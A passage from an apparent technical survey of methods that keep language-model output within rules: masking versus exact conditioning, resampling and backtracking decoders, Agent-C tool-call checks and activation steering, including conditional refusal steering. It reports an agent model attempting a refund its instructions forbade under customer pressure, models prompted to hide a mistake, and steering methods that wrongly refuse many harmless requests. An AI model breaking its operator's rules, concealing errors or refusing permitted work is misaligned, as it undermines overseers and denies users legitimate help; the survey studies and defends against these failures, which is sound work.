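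| 100 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The gap can be much larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, whereas conditioning gives it 1/17.

The mask goes wrong because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is. Let g(v) be the probability that the model, writing freely after token v, would end with a valid output. Exact conditioning chooses the next token with probability

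P(v)·g(v) / Σᵤ P(u)·g(u)

Masking replaces every g above zero with 1. In the binary example, two of the four endings after 0 are valid, so g is 1/2. After 1 only one of four is valid, so g is 1/4. The first digit should therefore be 0 two-thirds of the time. (A value function estimates the same kind of quantity, with "safe" in place of "valid".)

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking matches conditioning at a given step only if g is the same for every permitted token. They also show that the KL divergence between the two is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the largest g to the smallest. Masking is therefore nearly harmless when every permitted token leaves the model about equally likely to finish correctly, and most harmful when one of them leaves it almost no chance of doing so. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to systems in which a small model drafts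 text for a larger one to check.

### The cost of each step, and of a whole text

Let α be the total probability of the tokens that the mask leaves available. Renormalisation divides each of their probabilities by α, so the ratio of new to old is 1/α for every one of them, and the KL divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σᵥ Q(v) ln(1/α) = −ln α

If a model is about to answer in prose and gives an opening brace a probability of 0.01, forcing the brace inserts a token with a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

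Over a text of n tokens the divisions multiply:

Q(text) = P(text) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

The total divergence is therefore the sum of −ln α over the steps, averaged over the texts the model writes under the mask. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call this sum a "projection tax" in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*.

In the binary example, writing 100 takes two steps at which only half the probability is available, and writing either of the other strings takes one. Masking averages 1.5 such steps, so its KL divergence from the original model is 1.5 × ln 2, or 1.04 nats. Conditioning has a divergence of −ln(3/8), or 0.98 nats, the minimum for any method that always obeys the rule. Masking one step at a time adds only 0.06 nats to that minimum.

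A mask distorts the content when the product of the α's differs between valid outputs, so the total can be large without any distortion. For example, if every valid output starts with the same brace, forcing that brace divides all their probabilities by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged.

### Sentences whose natural endings are all forbidden

For safety, these differences matter most when a harmless opening nearly always leads to harmful text. Suppose that after "You are a", a model writes "complete" with probability 0.60 and "good" with probability 0.40. After "complete", 95% of continuations are insults on the developer's list, 4% are insults the developer missed, and 1% are harmless. After "good", all continuations are harmless.

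| Output | Model alone | Masked | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "complete" + listed insult | 0.570 | 0 | 0 |
| "complete" + unlisted insult | 0.024 | 0.480 | 0.056 |
| "complete" + harmless word | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| "good" + harmless word | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.930 |

The mask allows "complete" because a valid ending exists. After that word, the mask leaves only 5% of the probability, most of it on insults missing from the list. The total probability of an insult falls only from 0.59 to 0.48. Conditioning on the same list lowers it to 0.06, because the model then rarely starts the sentence.

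Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a mask never lowers the probability of an output that the rule permits, because each α is at most 1. They use this to show that a mask can't hurt a correct answer that the rule permits. The same inequality means that a mask can't make a harmful output less likely if the rule permits it. In the example, masking makes the unlisted insults 20 times as likely and leaves the probability of "good" unchanged. Conditioning instead raises the probability of every valid output, including the unlisted insults, by a factor of 2.3.

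### Choosing among whole outputs

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to get the exact conditional distribution. The model writes complete responses until a program finds one that follows the rule. The average number of attempts is 1/P(valid), which could be thousands for a strict format that the model rarely produces unprompted. A ban on a list of slurs usually takes far fewer attempts, because a well-behaved model seldom writes them. If 5% of its responses break the rule, it needs 1.05 attempts on average. If a user provokes the model and 99% of responses break the rule, the average is 100 attempts, and a developer would do better to stop after a few and return a fixed refusal. The service also can't show any text until a complete response passes the check.

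In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) introduce Gen-C, a method for cases where rejection takes too long, and test it on toxic text. The model first writes a whole sentence freely. At each position, Gen-C then computes how probable every other token would be if the rest of the sentence stayed the same. It treats the positions as independent, which lets it apply the rule exactly, and draws new sentences that obey the rule. It weights these candidates to correct for the approximation and picks one in proportion to its weight. With enough candidates, the results approach the exact conditional distribution.

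Because Gen-C works on the whole sentence, it can change words before the forbidden one. In the paper's illustration, a sentence that begins "He's full of" and ends in a swearword becomes "He's full time employed", whereas a mask could have changed only the last word.

They applied the rule that no word from a list of profanity and slurs may appear, and used sentence openings from Gehman and colleagues' collection. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B wrote at least one toxic continuation for an opening. (The paper gives the number of continuations as 25 in one place and 5 in another.)

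| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 38.3% | 7.6% | 14.45 |
| Masking listed words | 32.4% | 6.9% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C, same list | 28.0% | 6.4% | 14.50 |

On toxic openings, Gen-C reduced toxicity by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the mask, at the same perplexity. Both methods use the same word list, so the difference supports the idea that a mask often acts too late. But almost three-quarters of the toxic results remained under Gen-C, so most of the toxicity didn't depend on the listed words.

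Gen-C also requires a lot of computation. The published algorithm evaluates every version of the sentence that differs from the original in one token, which is about two million versions for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), avoided this computation during generation by using a similar rule to train the model.

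### Learning from dead ends

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a method for estimating g. Their algorithm, ASAp, initially treats every permitted token as leading to a valid ending. With each output the model writes, the algorithm records the forbidden continuations it met and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led to them. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes these estimates as always too high but steadily improving.

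ASAp's improvement comes too late for most safety uses because it depends on repeated outputs for the same prompt, and a chatbot usually answers a prompt once. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down when there are many, because it has to discover each one separately. This matters for harmful text, which can take a great many forms. The method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the record of dead ends but discards invalid outputs instead of forcing the model past them, so every accepted output is an exact sample.

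Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found a way to use the information within a single output. Their method, *AdapTrack*, goes back when a mask has removed too much probability. In their main example, a programmer wants the rank of a matrix, and the model gives these probabilities to three function names:

| Function | Exists in this version? | Model alone | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | no | 57.44% | 0 |
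| `linalg.matrix_rank` | yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask allows "matrix" because `matrix_power` starts with that word. The mask then blocks "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point, so the model writes the name of a function that does something else.

AdapTrack uses the discovery to recalculate the probability of the first choice. Without `matrix_rank`, the probability of "matrix" should have been 0.55%, not 60.46%. It therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another token. The overall probability of drawing "matrix" and then keeping it is the correct 0.55%.

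Paech and colleagues' Antislop sampler also backtracks, but always to the first token of the listed phrase. In "You are a complete idiot", it would return to just after "complete", where nearly every continuation is an insult. AdapTrack's rule would go back to "complete" and keep it about 12% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on functions whose names had changed between versions of a software library. With the new version installed, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced the right name 11% of the time with masking and 51% with AdapTrack. On real code from GitHub, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B improved from 36% to 49%. AdapTrack called the model about 20% more often than masking did for the old library version and 60% more often for the new one, and going back at most eight tokens gave nearly the full benefit. In a separate test, AdapTrack's outputs were on average about 1.5 nats closer to the exact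 distribution than masking's, while ASAp's were slightly further from it than masking's. AdapTrack adds modest computation compared with Gen-C, but Li and colleagues tested only code and formal languages, where a program can reliably detect invalid outputs.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending in advance

Dang and colleagues estimate g before the model writes anything. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text, to imitate the language model. It is simple enough that they can combine it with an automaton and calculate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending.

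These estimates guide a method called sequential Monte Carlo. The program writes several versions of the text in parallel, regularly drops those that look unlikely under the exact distribution, and copies the better ones. With more versions, the result comes closer to the exact distribution. When a plain mask proposes the next tokens, many versions run into dead ends, so the program needs a lot of them. In tests on tool calls, database queries and sentences that had to include given words, Dang and colleagues' estimates brought the method close to the exact distribution with significantly fewer versions. A developer has to train the simpler model for each language model, and every parallel version takes extra computation. The rule must also fit a finite automaton, which is possible for a list of forbidden words but not for a judgement about meaning.

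### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues leave the mask unchanged but have the model write a draft without it first. The model then writes the final output under the mask, with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required format and the intended content more probable, so the mask removes less probability.

For example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. Under the mask it wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1, but it gave the correct answer, 14, when it wrote a draft first. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 32.9% to 43.5%. A one-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on the GSM8K school maths problems. Drafting means writing the answer twice, though a smaller model can produce the final version.

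Drafting solves a different problem from Gen-C or AdapTrack, which are designed to reproduce the model's own distribution over valid outputs. That distribution can itself be poor if the format leaves no room to work out the answer, and the draft provides that room.

However, drafting could backfire when the goal is to suppress harm. The draft states the intended meaning, and the second step preserves it as closely as the rule allows. If the draft is an insult and the rule is a list of banned words, the output will probably be a close paraphrase of the insult. The method suits rules about format, where the developer wants to keep the meaning.

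### When constraints help and when they hurt

Earlier studies found that strict formats lowered accuracy by 10% to 30%, and Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on eleven open models and found that most of the loss came from the prompt. In the earlier comparisons, the prompt often asked for free reasoning in one condition and reasoning inside JSON in the other. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same, adding constraints almost always preserved or improved accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because the draft that Reddy and colleagues have the model write also gives it space to reason freely. Both support letting the model reason first and constraining only the final answer.

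The benefit depends on what the rule excludes. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when the rule enforced only the JSON format and 71.0% when it also required exactly four letters. This 17.4-point gain was the largest. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" gave mixed results, including a 6.6% loss for one model on competition mathematics.

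A rule that excludes correct answers can lower a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues used a checker to block code with type errors, which are operations on the wrong kind of data, as StarCoder2 wrote it. The model solved 52% of one set of programming tasks with the checker and 57% without it, because the checker rejected some correct programs.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test related to content filtering. Models had to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but the rule allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points, and Qwen3.5-4B still conveyed the right verdict 86% of the time. The researchers call this promising for content filtering because the model can still do its task without the forbidden words. But the method fails if a developer wants to suppress the verdict itself. The test made this failure especially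 likely, because every permitted word expressed a verdict.

### Secure code and agents' tool calls

Constraints work best for safety when the harm has a precise form. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied them to insecure code. They adapted 91 programming tasks from two existing collections, all of which invite known weaknesses such as reading past the end of a list, and wrote new tests to check whether each program works. For each task, they specified text that the code had to contain or avoid. A rule might require the code to check that a position lies within the list, a requirement that a list of forbidden words could not express.

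They counted only programs that were both secure and correct. This matters because a secure program can still be useless. A specially trained version of the model CodeGen produced secure code 72% of the time by an older measure that ignored correctness, but it succeeded only 29% of the time by the new measure, 3 points better than the original. The constraints raised CodeGen's score to 51%, while the trained version reached at most 36% without them. All six open models improved with constraints and did better than GPT-4 without them. But Fu and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, knowing which weakness each task would provoke. A developer who doesn't know that in advance would probably see a smaller gain.

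Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Agent-C, a system that constrains AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling outside programs known as tools. Agent-C enforces rules about the order and content of the calls. For example, a rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. As the agent writes a call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the earlier calls would break a rule. If so, the system goes back and has the model write a different call. With closed models, whose full probabilities developers can't see, it has the model write the whole call again.

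Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where some customers tried to get around the rules. In one case, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it, and Agent-C blocked the attempt.

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed tasks, alone | With Agent-C |
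|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules on their own, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. An agent can describe a forbidden refund in many ways, but it can move money only by making a tool call, and the system checks every call before the tool runs. The weak point is the set of rules. If another tool can also move money and the developer wrote no rule for it, the agent can still make the payment.

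## Activation steering: changing the model's state instead of its word scores

Penalties, blocks and formal rules all change the model's scores after it has computed them. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the model's internal activations, which lets a developer push a whole response away from insults without a word list. However, the developer no longer knows exactly which words will change, or by how much.

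### Making the vector

The developer starts with two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour to be changed, such as insulting and polite replies to the same messages. The model reads every text, and the program records the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each reply, and then averages over each set. The steering vector is the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for the texts that show the behaviour and μ₋ the average for those that don't. What the two sets share largely cancels, but any other difference between them stays in the vector. If the insulting replies are also shorter, v points towards short replies too.

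The example sets can be small. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts that call for a behaviour and five that call for its opposite, then combined each with 20 questions, for 200 examples per behaviour. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) made a vector that causes a model to refuse. They attached openings such as "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure! Let me" to 100 ordinary instructions, then used the direction along which the examples varied most as the vector.

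Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) instead trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and used its weights as the direction. In three of four comparisons, this direction was nearly the same as the difference of averages, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. In the fourth, where the two sets overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

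### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The program adds the vector v to the model's state h at a chosen layer, h′ = h + αv, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of two models. Steering worked best at layers 26 to 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, so a developer has to repeat the search for each model.

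Which tokens the program steers matters just as much. In one test, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) told Llama to hide a mistake it had made, and a judge model scored its honesty from 0 to 100. Llama scored 24 without steering. A fixed vector raised the score to 75 when the program steered every token, including the prompt, but only to 38 when it steered the response alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction.

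The strength α has no natural unit, because its effect depends on the lengths of the vector and the activations. Herbster and colleagues scaled their fixed vector so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average distance between the two sets. Adding a vector also changes an activation's length. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an alternative that rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length.

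Developers mostly find α by trial and error. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, suggest finding the strength at which the text clearly breaks down, then searching lower strengths for one that produces most of the wanted behaviour within a fixed limit on lost quality. Herbster and colleagues required coherence to stay at or above 90% of its normal score. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, allowed the text's perplexity under the unsteered model to rise by at most 20%.

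### A soft penalty on every token at once

The link between steering and logit penalties is clearest at the very end of the model. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation h by an output matrix W, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. (The model first rescales h to a standard size, which can be ignored for the moment.) Adding αv to h gives

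z′ = W(h + αv) = z + αW·v

Each token's logit changes by α times a(u), the dot product of that token's row with v, which measures how well the two align. If v is (1, 0.5) and the row for "idiot" is (0.8, 0.4), the alignment is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. After the softmax, the new probabilities are

P′(u) = P(u)·exp(α·a(u)) / Z

This is the same exponential reweighting that soft penalties use, with the alignment as the score. Steering the last activation therefore adds a bias to every token's logit, and one vector and one strength determine all of these biases. Dymetman's proof also applies, so no smaller change to the distribution would shift the average alignment as far. But alignment with v is only an approximate measure of insults, which are what the developer wanted to reduce.

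Suppose v points towards insults and the program subtracts it with a strength of 2, so α = −2. With invented alignments, the six-token example becomes:

| Next token | Alignment with v | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| moron | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| fool | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| person | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
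| friend | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| colleague | 0.0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Steering lowers the total probability of the three insults from 0.70 to 0.33, although nobody listed them. The probability of "person" also falls, perhaps because many of the insulting examples contained phrases like "horrible person". The KL divergence is 0.52 nats. An equal penalty of 1.57 on each of the three insults would lower their total to the same 0.33 with a divergence of 0.29 nats. The extra 0.22 nats come from steering's unequal treatment of the insults and its changes to harmless words, but steering doesn't require the developer to know which insults the model might use.

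In practice, steering vectors also affect harmless words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models very strongly towards twelve concepts and recorded which tokens became most likely. A vector for "impolite" made "stupid", "rude" and "insulting" more likely, but also "verbal", and one for "lying" made "truth" more likely. Evidently a vector can encode the subject of its examples as well as the behaviour.

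Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case where a last-layer vector did little more than a logit bias would. They trained vectors to improve a model's mathematics, and the last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly raised the probability of starting the answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of every prompt produced about three-quarters of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B the favoured word was "Step", though that vector did not match any single token as closely.

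### What happens as the strength grows

A soft penalty turns into a hard block as it grows, but steering turns into something else. The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

dP′(u)/dα = P′(u)·(a(u) − ā)

where ā is the average alignment under the current probabilities. As α changes, so does that average, and a word that gained at first can start to lose. In the example, the probability of "colleague" climbs from 0.05 to 0.17 at a strength of 3, but at a strength of 10 it is back to 0.06 and "friend" has 0.94. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall like this in a simplified model, and they observed the same pattern in real ones.

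When αv is much larger than h, the rescaling before the output matrix shrinks h's contribution to almost nothing. The model then computes its next word almost entirely from v, so the output barely depends on the prompt.

Weak steering also makes a model's predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for a model that has learned its training data perfectly, the average prediction error grows with α² when the steering strength α is near zero, so doubling a small strength quadruples the increase. On a million tokens of web text, the error rose as α moved away from zero in every model they tested, and levelled off at high strengths. A soft penalty has the same drawback, since it also moves the model away from the probabilities it learned.

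### Vectors added at earlier layers

Developers usually steer in the middle of the model, where the effect on the logits has no such simple form. Each layer adds its output to its input, so αv itself passes through to the end. But every later layer also reads the changed activation and computes something different from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues collect all of this in an extra term, R(α):

z′ = W·norm(h + αv + R(α))

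Here "norm" is the rescaling and h is the activation at the steered layer. R depends on the prompt and is not proportional to α, so no fixed table of penalties can describe the vector's effect.

To measure how far the effect drifts, Sinii and colleagues compared the shifts that vectors from different layers caused in the final activation. The shift from a last-layer vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the shifts from earlier layers. Multiplying an early vector by W can therefore be a poor guide to that vector's effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* builds on *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), in which a vector at layer 2 aligned best with programming terms, though it was meant to improve school mathematics. At layer 30, the vector aligned with linking words such as "because" and "therefore".

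The same complexity makes early steering attractive. A penalty on "idiot" comes too late once the model has written "You complete and utter". A steering vector that acts from the first token may keep the model from starting that sentence.

However, steering cannot guarantee that the model will never write a particular string. It leaves every logit finite, so every token keeps some probability. This is true at any steering strength because the rescaling limits the size of the final activation. In Candussio and colleagues' game of Taboo, descriptions written under feature steering broke the rules far more often than those written under a mask. A developer who must exclude a particular slur still needs to block it or search the finished text for it.

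### Fifty behaviours, and a best strength for most of them

Bas and Novak tested how well steering works for different kinds of behaviour. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 towards 50 targets, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. They tried strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

For most targets, the behaviour grew stronger as steering strength increased, peaked at a low or moderate setting, and then faded as the text became incoherent. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 when the researchers simply told a model how to behave. If those averages include settings far beyond the peak, a well-chosen strength would reduce coherence and relevance less.

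Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found a curve that levels off instead of falling. The scoring may explain the difference. Their judge marked a concept as present or absent, so broken text full of rude words can still count as rude.

Steering did slightly better than a written instruction on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and on misbehaviour such as deception and flattery (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse on public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which require knowledge that a vector doesn't supply. An insulting manner is closer to a personality trait than to a biography, so steering may work on it too, but Bas and Novak only increased behaviours and didn't test suppressing them.

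They also tried to predict success without a full test. The distance between the positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with the steered model's scores (−0.045), so it was no use as a predictor. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A steering vector changes more than its target behaviour, even at a strength that keeps the text readable. Ong and colleagues measured this for 67 behaviours, including initiative, empathy and the use of analogies, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered one behaviour at a time at five strengths, generating about 128,000 responses per model. Another model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect on each behaviour that wasn't steered is the slope of its score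 against the steering strength.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Some were far larger, such as a 1.09-point rise in initiative from steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies clearly.

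A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made the model either more expansive, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. Checking answer length isn't enough to catch this, because length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

Comparing the directions of steering vectors gives developers only limited help in predicting side effects. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way, explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and its best variant explained 23%. One reason is that the similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used to steer, while the side effects often differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were reliable,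 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

The most common safety check of this kind also failed. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusals, so a vector with low similarity may still affect them.

Their own forecast works better. It fits a linear map A that predicts later activations from earlier ones in ordinary text, and a linear probe r for each behaviour that recognises it in the later activations. The predicted effect of vector v on that behaviour is

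r·(Av)

This has the same form as a token's alignment with v, except that a behaviour replaces the token and a fitted map replaces the layers in between. For the tenth of side effects that the forecast ranked largest, it predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast predicts size less accurately, so it is most useful for helping a developer decide which behaviours to test first.

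All of this depends on a judge model's scores. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 important behaviours by hand, the ratings matched the judge's scores well enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

A fixed vector changes every token, including those in a perfectly polite sentence. Herbster and colleagues designed two methods that leave such tokens alone. Here the direction v̂, scaled to length 1, points towards the good behaviour. For each token, the program computes the projection ρ = h·v̂, which measures how far the activation already points that way, and compares it with the classifier's dividing line m. If ρ is at least m, nothing changes. Otherwise the program applies one of two corrections:

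steer to target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

steer to mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The first method moves every bad token to the same target value s. The second, at α = 1, reflects the token across the dividing line m, so the correction grows with the token's distance from the line. If m is 0 and s is 5, the first method moves tokens at −0.1 and −3 to 5, while the second moves them to 0.1 and 3, respectively.

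The settings that worked best were much stronger. The target lay 24 to 36 standard deviations beyond the average good example, and the mirror method used an α of 3 or 4. At α = 4, the token at −3 would move to 21.

Herbster and colleagues developed the methods on dishonesty and coldness, then tested them on toxicity. A system prompt told each model to insult and demean the people a user mentioned. A judge scored the replies to 42 messages from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less toxic text.

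| Setting | Llama-3.3-70B, non-toxicity | Coherence | Qwen3.6-27B, non-toxicity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 89.2 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 94.4 |
| Abusive instructions, no steering | 19.6 | 85.5 | 20.8 | 91.4 |
| Fixed vector | 85.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| Steer to target | 83.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 94.3 |
| Steer to mirror | 79.0 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 94.6 |

All three methods largely reversed the effect of the abusive instruction. This result is based on average scores, which don't show what share of replies still contained an insult.

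The methods differ sharply in how much they degrade responses to ordinary requests. Herbster and colleagues compared steered and unsteered Llama on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where a win rate of 0.5 means no loss. With the fixed vector, the rate was 0.37 at the lowest strength and 0.06 at a strength of 3, which is the strength used in the table. It stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 for the target method and between 0.49 and 0.53 for the mirror method. They steered three layers later in this comparison than in the toxicity test, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The fixed vector's coherence score of 90.5 does not reflect this loss in quality.

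The dividing line can still fall in the wrong place. Steering Llama towards honesty with the target method cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.2 to 65.8. Many neutral tokens lay on the dishonest side of the line, so the program corrected text that had nothing wrong with it. Llama scored 78.9 with the mirror method, and the problem did not appear on Qwen.

The selective methods also did better in long conversations. Over ten turns with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed vector but stayed stable under the mirror method. None of the three methods measurably slowed the model, which took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering, whereas backtracking and extra models can take several times as long.

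### Steering only when a request is harmful

Refusal needs a different kind of selectivity. A vector that makes a model refuse works on every request, and in Lee and colleagues' example the steered model would not even name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), adds a test:

h′ = h + f·αv

Here f is 1 if the activation passes a similarity test against a second vector, the condition vector, and 0 otherwise. The condition vector comes from contrasting 4,050 harmful requests with ordinary ones. A search then found the layer and threshold that best separated the two. Once the test succeeds, the program adds the refusal vector at every later step.

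Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse hate speech or requests for legal opinions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

On 450 harmful requests, CAST raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3%. On 500 harmless requests, the rate rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Harmless requests are far more common, so even this small increase can add more mistaken refusals than correct ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, CAST adds 64 correct refusals and about 139 mistaken ones.

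Those harmless requests were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PatchBench*. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests it had answered and generated 29 variations of each. Nineteen reworded the request but kept its harmful purpose, five kept the question's structure but made it harmless, and five used the same alarming words in a harmless request. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful versions and how often it still answered the harmless ones.

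| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful refused | Harmless answered | Gemma-3-4B, harmful refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |

AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each request, using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses a trained matrix, rather than an on–off switch, to compute a steering vector from each activation. This vector is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones.

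All three selective methods refused fewer harmless requests than the plain vector did, but on Llama they still refused a quarter to a third of them. Canesse and colleagues chose these requests to resemble harmful ones, so the methods would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. Testing only with a general exam would not have revealed the problem, because with CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by 0.07 points while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by 26.3 points.

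On Llama, AlphaSteer's mistaken refusals were mostly of harmless questions structured like harmful ones. On Gemma, CAST was more likely to refuse harmless questions that contained alarming words, as a crude word list would.

Steering can also lead the model to answer a detected request with a constructive alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) combines this with refusal steering. But any method that looks for harm only in the request will miss an insult that appears halfway through an innocent story. To catch it, a developer would need a check on every token, like Herbster and colleagues' dividing line.

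## Soft and hard methods tested on the same task

When a check flags a token as bad, the program can either make that token less likely or remove it. Developers easily confuse this choice with the choice of what to check for. The program can compare each token with a list of words, or estimate how likely the response is to end up harmful if the model picks that token.

Many experiments change both how words are suppressed and how those words are chosen. For example, Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing reduced threatening text more than blocking listed words did, but that could be because it used a penalty instead of a block or because it didn't depend on a list.

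Some newer papers compare soft and hard versions more directly. Einbinder and colleagues do so for harmful answers, and *CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so for needless reasoning. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) studies copied text, and *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) studies robot movements. The table classifies their methods and some older ones.

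| What the check looks for | Scaled down | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed words or passages | Logit penalties, vocabulary shift, CALM's growing penalty | Word filters, MemFree, CALM's hard mask |
| Estimated harm of a continuation | DExperts, PPLM, Controlled Decoding, ARGS, CARDS, Anchored Decoding, SafeDec's reweighting | Value-filtered decoding, SafeDec's hard mask |

Only a comparison within one row isolates the effect of scaling down or removing.

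### Fixed word lists

Gehman and colleagues ran an early comparison on GPT-2 in 2020. Besides the word filter, they tried a vocabulary shift, which learns a score for how typical each token is of toxic or non-toxic documents and adds three times that score to the token's logit. They also tried PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations at each step to lower the toxicity rating given by a classifier. The table shows how often at least one continuation of an opening was toxic.

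| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |

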